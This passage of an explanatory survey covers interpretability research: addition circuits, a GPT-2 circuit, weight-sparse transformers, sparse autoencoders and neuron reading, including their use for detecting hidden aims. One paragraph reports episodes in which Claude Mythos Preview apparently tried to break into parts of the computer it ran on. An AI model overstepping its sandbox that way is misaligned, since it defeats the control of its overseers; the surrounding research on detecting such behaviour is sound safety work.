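Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor falls to zero when a and b are opposite each other on a circle. The network compensates by using several circles, each with different opposite pairs. Accuracy fell to 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, but was 91.4% when they kept three.

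They also tested both formulas on the constant-attention network, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula accounted for over 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. The Clock formula describes the wrong algorithm for this network, yet its 75% falls within the 60 to 80% that Barez and colleagues give for a typical circuit, which should worry anyone who relies on partial explanations.

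Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it abruptly between Clock and Pizza. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel, and others used no circles at all. This variety counts against the strong form of the universality claim in *Zoom In*, though circles did recur in many of the networks. Pizza is also slight evidence against Yudkowsky's prediction of untranslatable concepts. Nobody had described it before, and Zhong and colleagues call it less intuitive than Clock, but people could understand it once they had found it. However, the search was much easier because they already understood addition.

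### One sentence pattern in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, learned from ordinary web text and does many things at once, so its behaviors are harder to isolate than those of a network that only adds. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied one of these behaviors. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, with an average gap of 3.56 between the two scores.

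The group traced the behaviour backwards from the output. They ran the model on one of these sentences, but replaced one attention head's output along one path with its output for a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John" shrank, that path mattered. They then looked for the heads that fed into those they had found, and repeated the process back towards the input.

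The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Others carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it turns the final heads' attention away from "John". The final heads, called name movers, copy the name they attend to, which is "Mary". When the researchers disabled all the name movers, the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John" shrank by only 5%, because backup heads that had been doing little began copying the name instead. Other heads lower the correct answer's score, perhaps to stop the model being too confident.

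Wang and colleagues held the attention heads outside the circuit at average values, left the model's neurons running, and found that 87% of the gap remained. They also tested completeness, meaning whether the circuit contains everything the model uses. If it does, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should damage both equally. It did when they removed heads at random or a class at a time. But when they searched for the removals that would make the circuit and the model differ most, the difference reached 3.09, close to the original gap of 3.56. A simpler circuit without the backup heads scored about as well on faithfulness and just as badly in the worst-case search.

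The circuit passed random checks but failed an adversarial one, and safety claims have to hold up under adversarial checks. The account also leaves out the model's neurons, although disabling all the blocks of neurons after the first layer destroys the ability.

The group used the circuit to predict, correctly, that repeating both names would confuse the model, since it relies on spotting the repeated name. When they repeated the second name by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of John instead produced errors in only 0.4% of cases, so the added length did not cause the errors. The group conceded that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit, and that they didn't fully understand what the heads were doing in the altered sentences.

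*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that faithfulness scores change substantially with seemingly insignificant choices about how to disable the rest of the model. It concluded that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the method used to test it. For the 87% score, for example, Wang and colleagues took their average values from sentences with the same grammar and different names, so the parts outside the circuit still supplied the information that a name belongs in the gap, and the circuit only had to supply which name.

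The sentence pattern remains a standard test case, though a heavily used one. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of the paper's prompts right, which shows how much the behaviour to be explained depends on the prompts and the scoring. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 outlines the circuit but credits it to Anthropic, although most of the researchers who found it worked at Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. If an AI system can recall the published answer, even with errors, its success on this test case no longer shows that it can discover a circuit itself.

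### Networks trained to have few connections

Researchers can try to train a less tangled network instead of untangling a finished one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) recounts earlier attempts to make networks more readable, including Tracr, a 2023 tool that compiles a human-written program into a transformer. The resulting network is readable because a person wrote the program, so researchers can learn little from it about what training produces. In 2022, another group changed the function that neurons apply, which increased the share of neurons responding to a single concept without making the model worse at language.

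In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections in transformers by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places and had less opportunity to mix unrelated features.

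The models learned to predict Python code. The group wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could do it with everything else frozen at its average value. A circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of roughly 86%. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well.

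The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) joined by nine connections. One neuron activates at any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. Removing the circuit's parts severely damaged the model's performance.

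Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, then compares the result with a threshold. The average falls as the text gets longer, so the circuit could mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. A flat list of ten tokens averages 0.1 and a nested list of the same length averages 0.2, so a threshold between the two separates them. A nested list of 40 tokens averages 0.05, which is below the threshold. The group found that long nested lists did cause errors in the complete model, and in dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than the circuit's small size, because the explanation correctly predicted a failure on new inputs and in networks the group had not dissected.

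Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of equal ability. Making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the group had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, lead author Leo Gao calls the extra computation "a terrible cost" but explains that it provides certainty that there are no interfering connections between features.

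Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match frontier systems. They propose building readable models up to the ability of GPT-3 (2020) and looking for the same patterns in larger ones. They also propose training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translation between their activations at each layer. In a preliminary test, they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string and translated that change into a dense four-layer model, which became much more likely to close the string with the other mark.

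### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A search for the smallest working circuit may find one that the full model doesn't use. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and reproduced the main result on two of three tasks, with a smaller and less consistent advantage on the third.

Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although there was no reason for the full model to contain one. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten nodes. A commenter on the post suggested that, with enough parts to choose from, a search can produce almost any result by deleting parts whose effects cancel.

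A further test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him" to match the first name. In the sentences used for the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right about 81% of the time, so it could not have been relying on the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the circuits from repeated searches were almost always wrong on those sentences. Although these circuits were small, readable and accurate on the examples used to find them, they used a rule the model did not follow.

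Drori regards this as a flaw in the search, not in weight-sparse training. Drori also froze deleted parts at zero because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages, which Gao and colleagues used, might have been more faithful. The prediction about long lists is less vulnerable to this criticism because the group confirmed it on the complete model.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed, without choosing a task to study. A language model then wrote a short rule for when that weight mattered, and the researchers tested the rule on text the language model had not seen. A rule counted only if it identified the places where the weight had its effect and left out the places where it had none.

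| Model | Sampled nonzero weights with a rule that held up |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 15% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 9.6% |
| Dense counterpart of the stories model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small dense language model | 0.4% |

Sparsity clearly helps, but about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model have no reliable short description, and the rules that held up describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) and *Sparse Transformer* (2026) continue work on the approach, and the latter proposes using such a model as a controlled testbed.

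### Choosing the behaviour first

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a researcher-day on each. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted. When Gao announced the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, posting as leogao (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked how the method would scale. He presumed that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals would involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The group also acknowledges that capable models may do complex things in ways that no simple description fits.

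Large models are hard to explain partly because of their size and partly because nobody has a complete list of their tasks or inputs. The addition network had a single task and 12,769 possible inputs, so its investigators could check every one. Wang and colleagues chose a sentence pattern before they looked for its circuit, and Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks to study. Gao and colleagues suggest applying their method to a narrow set of texts about deception or goal-seeking, but somebody would have to know which texts bring out the behaviour. These experiments are strong evidence that trained networks are not opaque by nature, but weak evidence about large models, because researchers cannot write test sentences for an aim they do not suspect.

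## Extracting features from large models

Researchers who explained small networks usually chose a behaviour first and then looked for the parts that produced it. Sharkey and colleagues describe the opposite order, in which researchers first split a network into parts and then work out what each part does. Since 2023 the main tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder. Its appeal for safety is that it can find concepts that nobody suspected were there.

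### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a network with two layers that researchers train on the activations of another model. Suppose x is the list of activations at one token. The first layer, the encoder, gives each feature i a strength:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned pattern that the encoder compares with the activations, and bᵢ is a bias. If the bias is negative, a weak match comes out as zero. The dictionary is a list of directions dᵢ, one for each feature, and it usually has many more entries than x has numbers. The second layer, the decoder, multiplies each direction by its feature's strength and adds the results to a constant c:

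x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the following loss, averaged over many tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strengths of the active features, and λ sets its weight. Each strength is multiplied by the length of its feature's direction because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

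In the triangle of three features in two neurons, the neurons' activations are 0.5 and 0.87 when features one and two are both at full strength. The decoder can rebuild this exactly from one unit each of directions one and two, at a penalty of 2λ. If the dictionary had a fourth entry pointing along (0.5, 0.87), one unit of it would give the same result at a penalty of λ. The penalty therefore favours a single entry for "one and two together" whenever the pair is common enough to justify one, so the dictionary that minimises the loss may not contain the features the network itself uses.

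The penalty also distorts the strengths. For a single feature with true strength a and a direction of length 1, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 2, a true strength of 5 becomes 4, and any strength below 1 becomes 0. Researchers call this shrinkage, and several variants of the autoencoder avoid it. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty and keeps the k largest strengths at each token. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each feature, sets strengths below it to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU has the best reconstruction for a given number of active features but needs the most tuning.

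### Giving a feature a label and testing it

In the autumn of 2023, two groups showed that the method worked on language models. One published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). The other, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic, applied the method to a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations, and mostly studied one with 4,096.

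One of its features responds to Arabic script. The group scored every token by how likely it was to be Arabic script and compared the scores with the feature's strength. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 98% where the feature is strongly active and 25% where it is barely active. The feature also misses some Arabic, including several examples of the prefix "al-" (meaning "the"), where a different feature is active instead.

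Specificity is how often the concept is present when the feature is active, and sensitivity is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. Sensitivity corresponds to the hit rate a safety inspection would need.

To test whether the network uses the feature, the group set it to zero, and the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens. When they instead held the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, the model produced Arabic script. No single neuron would have revealed the feature, since the neuron that best matched it responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second transformer, trained from a different random starting point, had a feature whose activity correlated with the first one's at 0.91, which is modest support for the universality claim in *Zoom In*.

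The group said it chose features that were easy to test, such as those for scripts and DNA sequences, which have exact definitions, unlike sarcasm. For a large dictionary, researchers therefore ask a language model to read passages on which a feature is active, write a label for the feature, and predict its activity on new passages.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used Claude 3 Opus to evaluate features from Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. They found 100 random features significantly easier to explain than 100 random neurons. To measure specificity, they had Claude 3 Opus rate how well passages matched a feature's proposed concept, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). They had more trouble measuring sensitivity because it is hard to collect an unbiased sample of text about a concept, especially an abstract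 one.

A label can also be too broad and still score well. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word stop" scores highly because it covers every case where the feature is active, although it also covers many where it isn't. They expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

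Templeton and colleagues tested one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet on several kinds of mistake before labelling it "errors in code". The feature was active on a misspelled variable name in a Python program and on the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not on the same kind of mistake in an English sentence. It was also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to a function. When they forced the feature to three times its maximum activation on a correct program, the model made up an error message. When they forced it to a large negative value on a faulty program, the model gave the answer the program would have produced without the fault.

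In the best-known demonstration, researchers set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its normal maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature's direction represents the concept, but weaker evidence about the feature's ordinary role, since no ordinary input would activate it nearly that strongly.

### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

It was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model until May 2024, when Anthropic published its results on Claude 3 Sonnet. OpenAI followed in June with a dictionary for GPT-4, with Leo Gao as lead author. The two groups reported their losses in different ways.

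| Model | Dictionary entries | Entries never active in testing | What the reconstruction keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, 2023 | 512 to 131,072 | Varies | 79% of the neurons' contribution to prediction, with 4,096 entries |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024 | 1 million, 4 million and 34 million | 2%, 35% and 65% | At least 65% of the variance in the activations |
| GPT-4, 2024 | 16 million | 7% | Predictions like those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power |

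The GPT-4 figure is the most informative because it measures how much of the model's ability the reconstruction preserves. Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer with the reconstruction, ran the rest of the model and measured how well it predicted text. It performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. A researcher who studies only the dictionary is therefore studying a noticeably weaker model than the one people use.

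The same GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2% on an older measure. That measure sets 0% at the model's performance with the activations replaced by zeros and 100% at its performance with them left untouched. Zeroing the activations damages the model so much that almost any reconstruction scores well.

Since then, published dictionaries have mostly expanded to more models and layers. Llama Scope has 256 autoencoders for one of Meta's open models, with up to about 128,000 entries each. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope has more than 400 for its open Gemma 2 models, with up to about a million entries each. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind says the trained tools total over a trillion parameters. These releases let researchers outside the large companies run their own tests, and most of the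 comparisons below depend on them.

### How many features are missing

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They ran the name of each borough through the model, took the five most active features and had a person judge whether any label identified that borough. A borough without its own feature may still be represented in the reconstruction, since the model can combine broader features. In their example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

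The missing concepts were mostly rare. Using 100 to 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), the group compared how often a name appears in training text with whether the dictionary had a feature for it. The chance of a name having a feature passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of active entries. A dictionary with 12 million active entries has about an even chance of including something mentioned once in 12 million tokens. The same chance for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would require about a billion active entries.

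The 30 million features Amodei counted in Claude 3 Sonnet are at most about 3% of his estimate of a billion or more concepts. The 30 million figure looks high, because only about 12 million of the 34 million entries in the published dictionary were active at any point in a sample of 10 million tokens. Some of the others may respond to things too rare to appear in the sample, but if most are useless, the share is closer to 1%. The estimate of a billion or more is a guess, and it depends on what counts as a feature.

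Training compute grows with the number of dictionary entries multiplied by the amount of data. Templeton and colleagues reason that if each feature must appear a fixed number of times in the training data, the data has to grow in proportion to the number of entries. Going from 12 million entries to a billion, a factor of 83, would then take about 7,000 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues found that the data needed for GPT-4 grew more slowly, roughly as the number of entries to the power 0.65. On that trend, the same increase would take about 1,500 times as much compute, though they expect the trend to stop holding at some size. They also found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

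### What the dictionaries get wrong

The missing features would matter less if a bigger dictionary eventually captured everything, but Gao and colleagues found evidence that it would not. They fitted a formula to the reconstruction error of many GPT-4 dictionaries, and it fitted much better when it included some error that remains at any dictionary size. At 32 active features per token, the formula implies that a 16-million-entry dictionary leaves about 30% of the variance unexplained and that an unlimited one would still leave about 20%.

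Researchers have suggested two possible reasons why the extracted features leave out some of the network's activity, without settling on either. The missing part may be noise, which needs no explanation, or it may be structure that a sum of a few directions can't capture, in which case the network could be using it. The difference doesn't matter much for most purposes, but someone trying to rule out a hidden aim would have to know which it is.

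Another fault is that the features found depend on the size of the dictionary. One feature for San Francisco in Anthropic's smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Researchers call this splitting. It can be harmless, as when a vague feature for "bank" separates into one for investment banks and one for river banks. But it means that whether a model "has a feature for deception" depends partly on the dictionary size researchers chose.

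Absorption is more serious for detection. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" in two directions at right angles, and both have strength 1 when the model reads "short". With two separate entries, the sparsity penalty would be 2λ. A single entry pointing midway between the two directions reconstructs the same activations with a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The sparsity penalty therefore tends to make training put the S-direction inside the "short" entry, so the general feature doesn't activate on "short" but still activates on other words that start with S. A feature for deceptive reasoning could similarly miss one kind of deception.

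Barez and colleagues describe finding such gaps by training a probe for the concept and looking for inputs where the probe responds but the feature doesn't. This works, but it requires a probe that already detects the concept.

Training the same autoencoder twice on the same data, with different random starting values, can also give substantially different dictionaries. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features match. Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30% matched between dictionaries of 131,000 entries trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B. Frequent, clear features tend to recur, while rare and context-specific ones vary. This makes it harder to search for a hidden aim, which would probably appear in the rarer features.

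If two equally good dictionaries disagree, they can't both be the list of features the network uses. These methods can recover a unique set of directions when the directions are close enough to perpendicular, but when they overlap heavily, several sparse combinations can produce the same activations, which is a reason to expect disagreement. Barez and colleagues think heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in language models, and they recommend treating any dictionary as one valid approximation among several. Such an approximation is not enough for enumerative safety, the plan to list every feature and check each one.

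### Casper's predictions about the Anthropic paper

In early May 2024, about two weeks before *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out, Stephen Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on autoencoders, each with a probability. He was 99% sure it would show features that looked convincing to the eye, 95% sure it would make easy edits to the model's behaviour, and 80% sure it would include a hand-picked demonstration of a useful kind of task.

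The other seven were practical achievements, and he gave none of them more than a 25% chance. He thought the most likely was removing a harmful behaviour as well as standard retraining methods could. He gave a 15% chance to using the dictionary to flag unusual inputs, and 5% to fixing a fault that the dictionary's training data didn't contain.

When the paper appeared, Casper judged that it had done only the first three of the ten things, which were the only ones he had rated above even odds. He still called the paper a disappointment. His probabilities add up to 3.74, the number of things he had expected it to do, so he reported its score as 3 − 3.74 = −0.74.

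That shortfall is small. If the ten outcomes were independent, the total would typically differ from its expected value by about one. He was also the only judge, and counting one of the three successes took some interpretation. The pattern in his forecast, which separated demonstrations from competitive results, holds up better. *Scaling Monosemanticity* had plenty of demonstrations. It compared features with neurons but not with the simpler tools an engineer would otherwise use for the same job.

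### Against probes and prompts

Other researchers made those comparisons within a year. The most influential came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built Gemma Scope and so had reason to want good results. In March 2025 the team reported trying to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including messages disguised to get past a model's safeguards. It tested whether a detector built on one set of messages would still work on quite different ones.

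An ordinary probe was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar messages. A detector using a single dictionary feature couldn't fit even the training examples well. One combining around twenty features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar messages. The team then trained autoencoders on chat conversations, in case the originals had missed concepts specific to chat, but this closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the reconstructed activations also did worse than probes trained on the real ones, so the reconstruction had lost information relevant to the task. The team cut back its work on autoencoders afterwards.

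A broader comparison pointed the same way. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, some of whom also worked with the DeepMind team, compared probes built on dictionary features with standard methods on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. They deliberately included conditions in which readable features ought to help, such as very few examples, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Dictionary features did better on some tasks. But when a selection procedure chose the best method for each task, adding dictionary features to the choices brought no consistent improvement. Dictionary features had also seemed useful for spotting mislabelled data and misleading patterns in a dataset, until the group got similar results with simpler tools.

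AxBench, a benchmark released in January 2025 by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, tested methods for detecting 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models and for steering the models' output toward them. On detection, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. A simple baseline scored about 0.94. It subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it, which gives a direction for that concept. Dictionary features, chosen by their labels, scored about 0.70.

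When the researchers chose the dictionary feature that best matched some labelled examples, rather than relying on the features' own labels, the score rose to about 0.92. Much of the detection failure therefore came from the labels. The dictionary often had a good feature for the concept, but the label pointed to a different one. This matters for safety work, because someone searching a dictionary of millions of features for "deception" has only the labels to search.

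In the steering test, a language model scored each output from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Outputs scored about 0.9 when the researchers asked for the concept in the prompt, and below 0.2 when they steered with a dictionary feature, whether they had chosen the feature by label or by examples.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov partly reversed the steering result later in 2025. They argued that some features mainly respond to a concept in the input while others mainly affect the output, and that researchers had been steering with the input features. Leaving out features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times better, close to methods trained on labelled examples. Prompting, the strongest baseline in AxBench, is still easier than steering.

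More recent evidence mostly confirms the negative results. Early in 2026, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from features they had chosen themselves, so that they could check which ones autoencoders recovered. The autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features. On real language models, they compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which one part stayed frozen at random values. The partly frozen versions scored almost as well, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily their features could be explained and 0.69 against 0.72 for classification. If that holds up, a high score for readable features is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. The 9% figure comes from artificial data, and recovery on real activations may be higher or lower.

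Barez and colleagues similarly conclude that better reconstruction at a given sparsity, the usual justification for new variants, doesn't reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. Some researchers have since gone back to interpreting neurons directly.

### Unknown features and known ones

Defenders of dictionaries reply that all these tests start with a concept researchers already have. For example, a probe trained on a few hundred harmful messages has an obvious advantage in detecting them over a dictionary that wasn't trained to do so. Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in 2025 that the negative results are about acting on known concepts, and that dictionaries are better suited to discovering unknown ones. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend probes for concepts researchers have already chosen and dictionaries for discovering which concepts a model represents.

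*Scaling Monosemanticity* shows the appeal of finding features without having to propose them first. In one example, the model was given a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, and had to fill in how John feels. The two features with the largest effect on the answer "sad" were one for wanting time alone and one for sadness. A probe for sadness would have found the second but not the first.

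According to a 2026 overview of the field by the blog Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic's researchers used an autoencoder on Claude Mythos Preview to study episodes in which the model tried to break into parts of the computer it was running on. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active during these episodes. Blocking them made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had been helping it recognise the danger and hold back. The features' labels were correct and useful in choosing what to test, but the obvious first guess, that blocking the features would stop the behaviour, was wrong.

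The claim that dictionaries help with discovery is harder to test than the claim that they help with detection, because there is no agreed count of what there is to discover. Discovery also depends on the dictionary containing the relevant concepts, and rare concepts are the most likely to be missing and the most likely to change when the dictionary is retrained. A dictionary sometimes reveals a problem that nobody suspected, but when it reveals none, an investigator can't tell whether the model has no problem or the dictionary lacks the concept for it.

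## Reading single neurons, 2023 to 2026

Sparse autoencoders became popular after most researchers had given up on reading neurons one at a time. According to *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), they gave up because one neuron can mix several meanings, because lists of neurons came without a stated threshold, and because readings from one study did not carry over to the next. But unlike learned features, neurons are parts of the model itself, so researchers can read them without allowing for the errors of a second network and can delete them to see what they do. In 2026 several groups returned to neurons, and one researcher claimed that most had been readable all along.

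### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. For each neuron, GPT-4 read passages marked with the neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used that explanation to simulate the neuron, guessing how active it would be at each token. The researchers scored the explanation by the correlation between the guesses and the real activations, which is near 1 when the two rise and fall together.

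Nick Cammarata, who had the idea of using GPT-4 in this way, has since described a neuron that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to voyages and steam engines. The table uses invented numbers to show how an explanation of such a neuron would score.

| Word in the passage | Real activation | Simulated from the label "the Titanic" |
|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 10 | 10 |
| voyage | 4 | 0 |
| steam engine | 3 | 0 |
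| recipe | 0 | 0 |

The correlation over these four words is 0.91. Without the first row, the simulated values are all zero, so the explanation predicts none of the remaining variation. The same explanation can therefore score well or badly depending on which passages the researchers choose and how much of the neuron's activity is weak.

OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, which AI Singapore reposted in 2024, that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) reports that about 1.7% of the neurons, or roughly 5,200, were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

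The 1.7% figure depends on the explainer as well as the neurons. OpenAI reported in its announcement that scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, and when GPT-4 revised its explanations after generating counterexamples. GPT-4 still did worse than people. Some of the difficulty lay in the neurons, because changing the explained model's activation function also improved scores.

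Good scores didn't guarantee good explanations either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a neuron was active on all the texts its explanation described and on no others, and whether the neuron carried the concept's influence on the model's behaviour. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates and little or no causal effect. The same year, Bricken and colleagues had a person rate the neurons of their one-layer transformer on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it.

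### One shape behind cats and cars

On 15 October 2026 Cammarata published his essay arguing that networks do not need untangling, because most of their neurons already have a coherent meaning. He labels the essay a working hypothesis. He was partly criticising his own work, since he had co-written *Zoom In*. He now works at Goodfire, a start-up developing the commercial interpretability platform Ember. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) lists Anthropic among its investors, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) puts its value in February 2026 at $1.25 billion. Goodfire benefits if people believe that networks are readable.

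Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, the photograph classifier, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long treated it as a standard case of one neuron with unrelated meanings. Cammarata looked at the pictures again and concluded that the neuron detects a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026) reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it.

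People can easily find something in common between two things after the fact, so the useful test of "V shape" is whether it predicts the neuron's responses to other pictures. The responses to pool tables and bullet trains are reasonable evidence that it does. According to HeadTopics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the underlying feature. This is a weaker claim than saying the neuron was never about cats and cars.

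In place of superposition, he proposes what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect things related to what it already detects, and can then learn to detect things related to those. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic.

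Both theories allow a neuron to respond to several things. Under superposition, features that don't resemble each other can share a neuron because they rarely occur together. Under recursive generalization, a chain of resemblances should connect them. Cammarata found a neuron in a frontier model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. The mix looked arbitrary, but when he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words.

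Cammarata makes a similar argument about a circuit in *Zoom In*, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. In 2020 he and Olah interpreted this as a way of storing the car feature so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99 to 100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had neurons for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than the mixtures of unrelated things that superposition would have led him to expect.

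This is good evidence that lack of space doesn't force a network to mix unrelated concepts, but it is less informative about language models. InceptionV1 sorts photographs into a thousand categories, while a language model benefits from remembering many rare facts, and rare features ended up in superposition in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues.

### Why 1.7% and 90% are different measurements

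In the essay, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that he also went back to GPT-2 XL and found one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons.

| | OpenAI project, 2023 | GPT-2 XL again, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
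|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as one item | A neuron | A neuron | One pole of a neuron |
| Question | Does a written explanation predict the activations? | Does the neuron have one main meaning? | Does the pole have one main job? |
| Items examined | All 307,200 | 500 | Preliminary samples |
| Share that passed | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. GPT-2 XL's neurons did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the difference between 1.7% and 70% comes from better tools and a different question. A sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, which is small compared with the uncertainty about what "one main meaning" includes.

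Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately raises the share further, because some neurons, such as the second one in the triangle of three features, fail as a whole although each pole passes. This way of counting makes sense in recent models, where a neuron's activation is often the product of two numbers, one acting as a gate and the other carrying a sign. The activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, with opposite effects on the residual stream.

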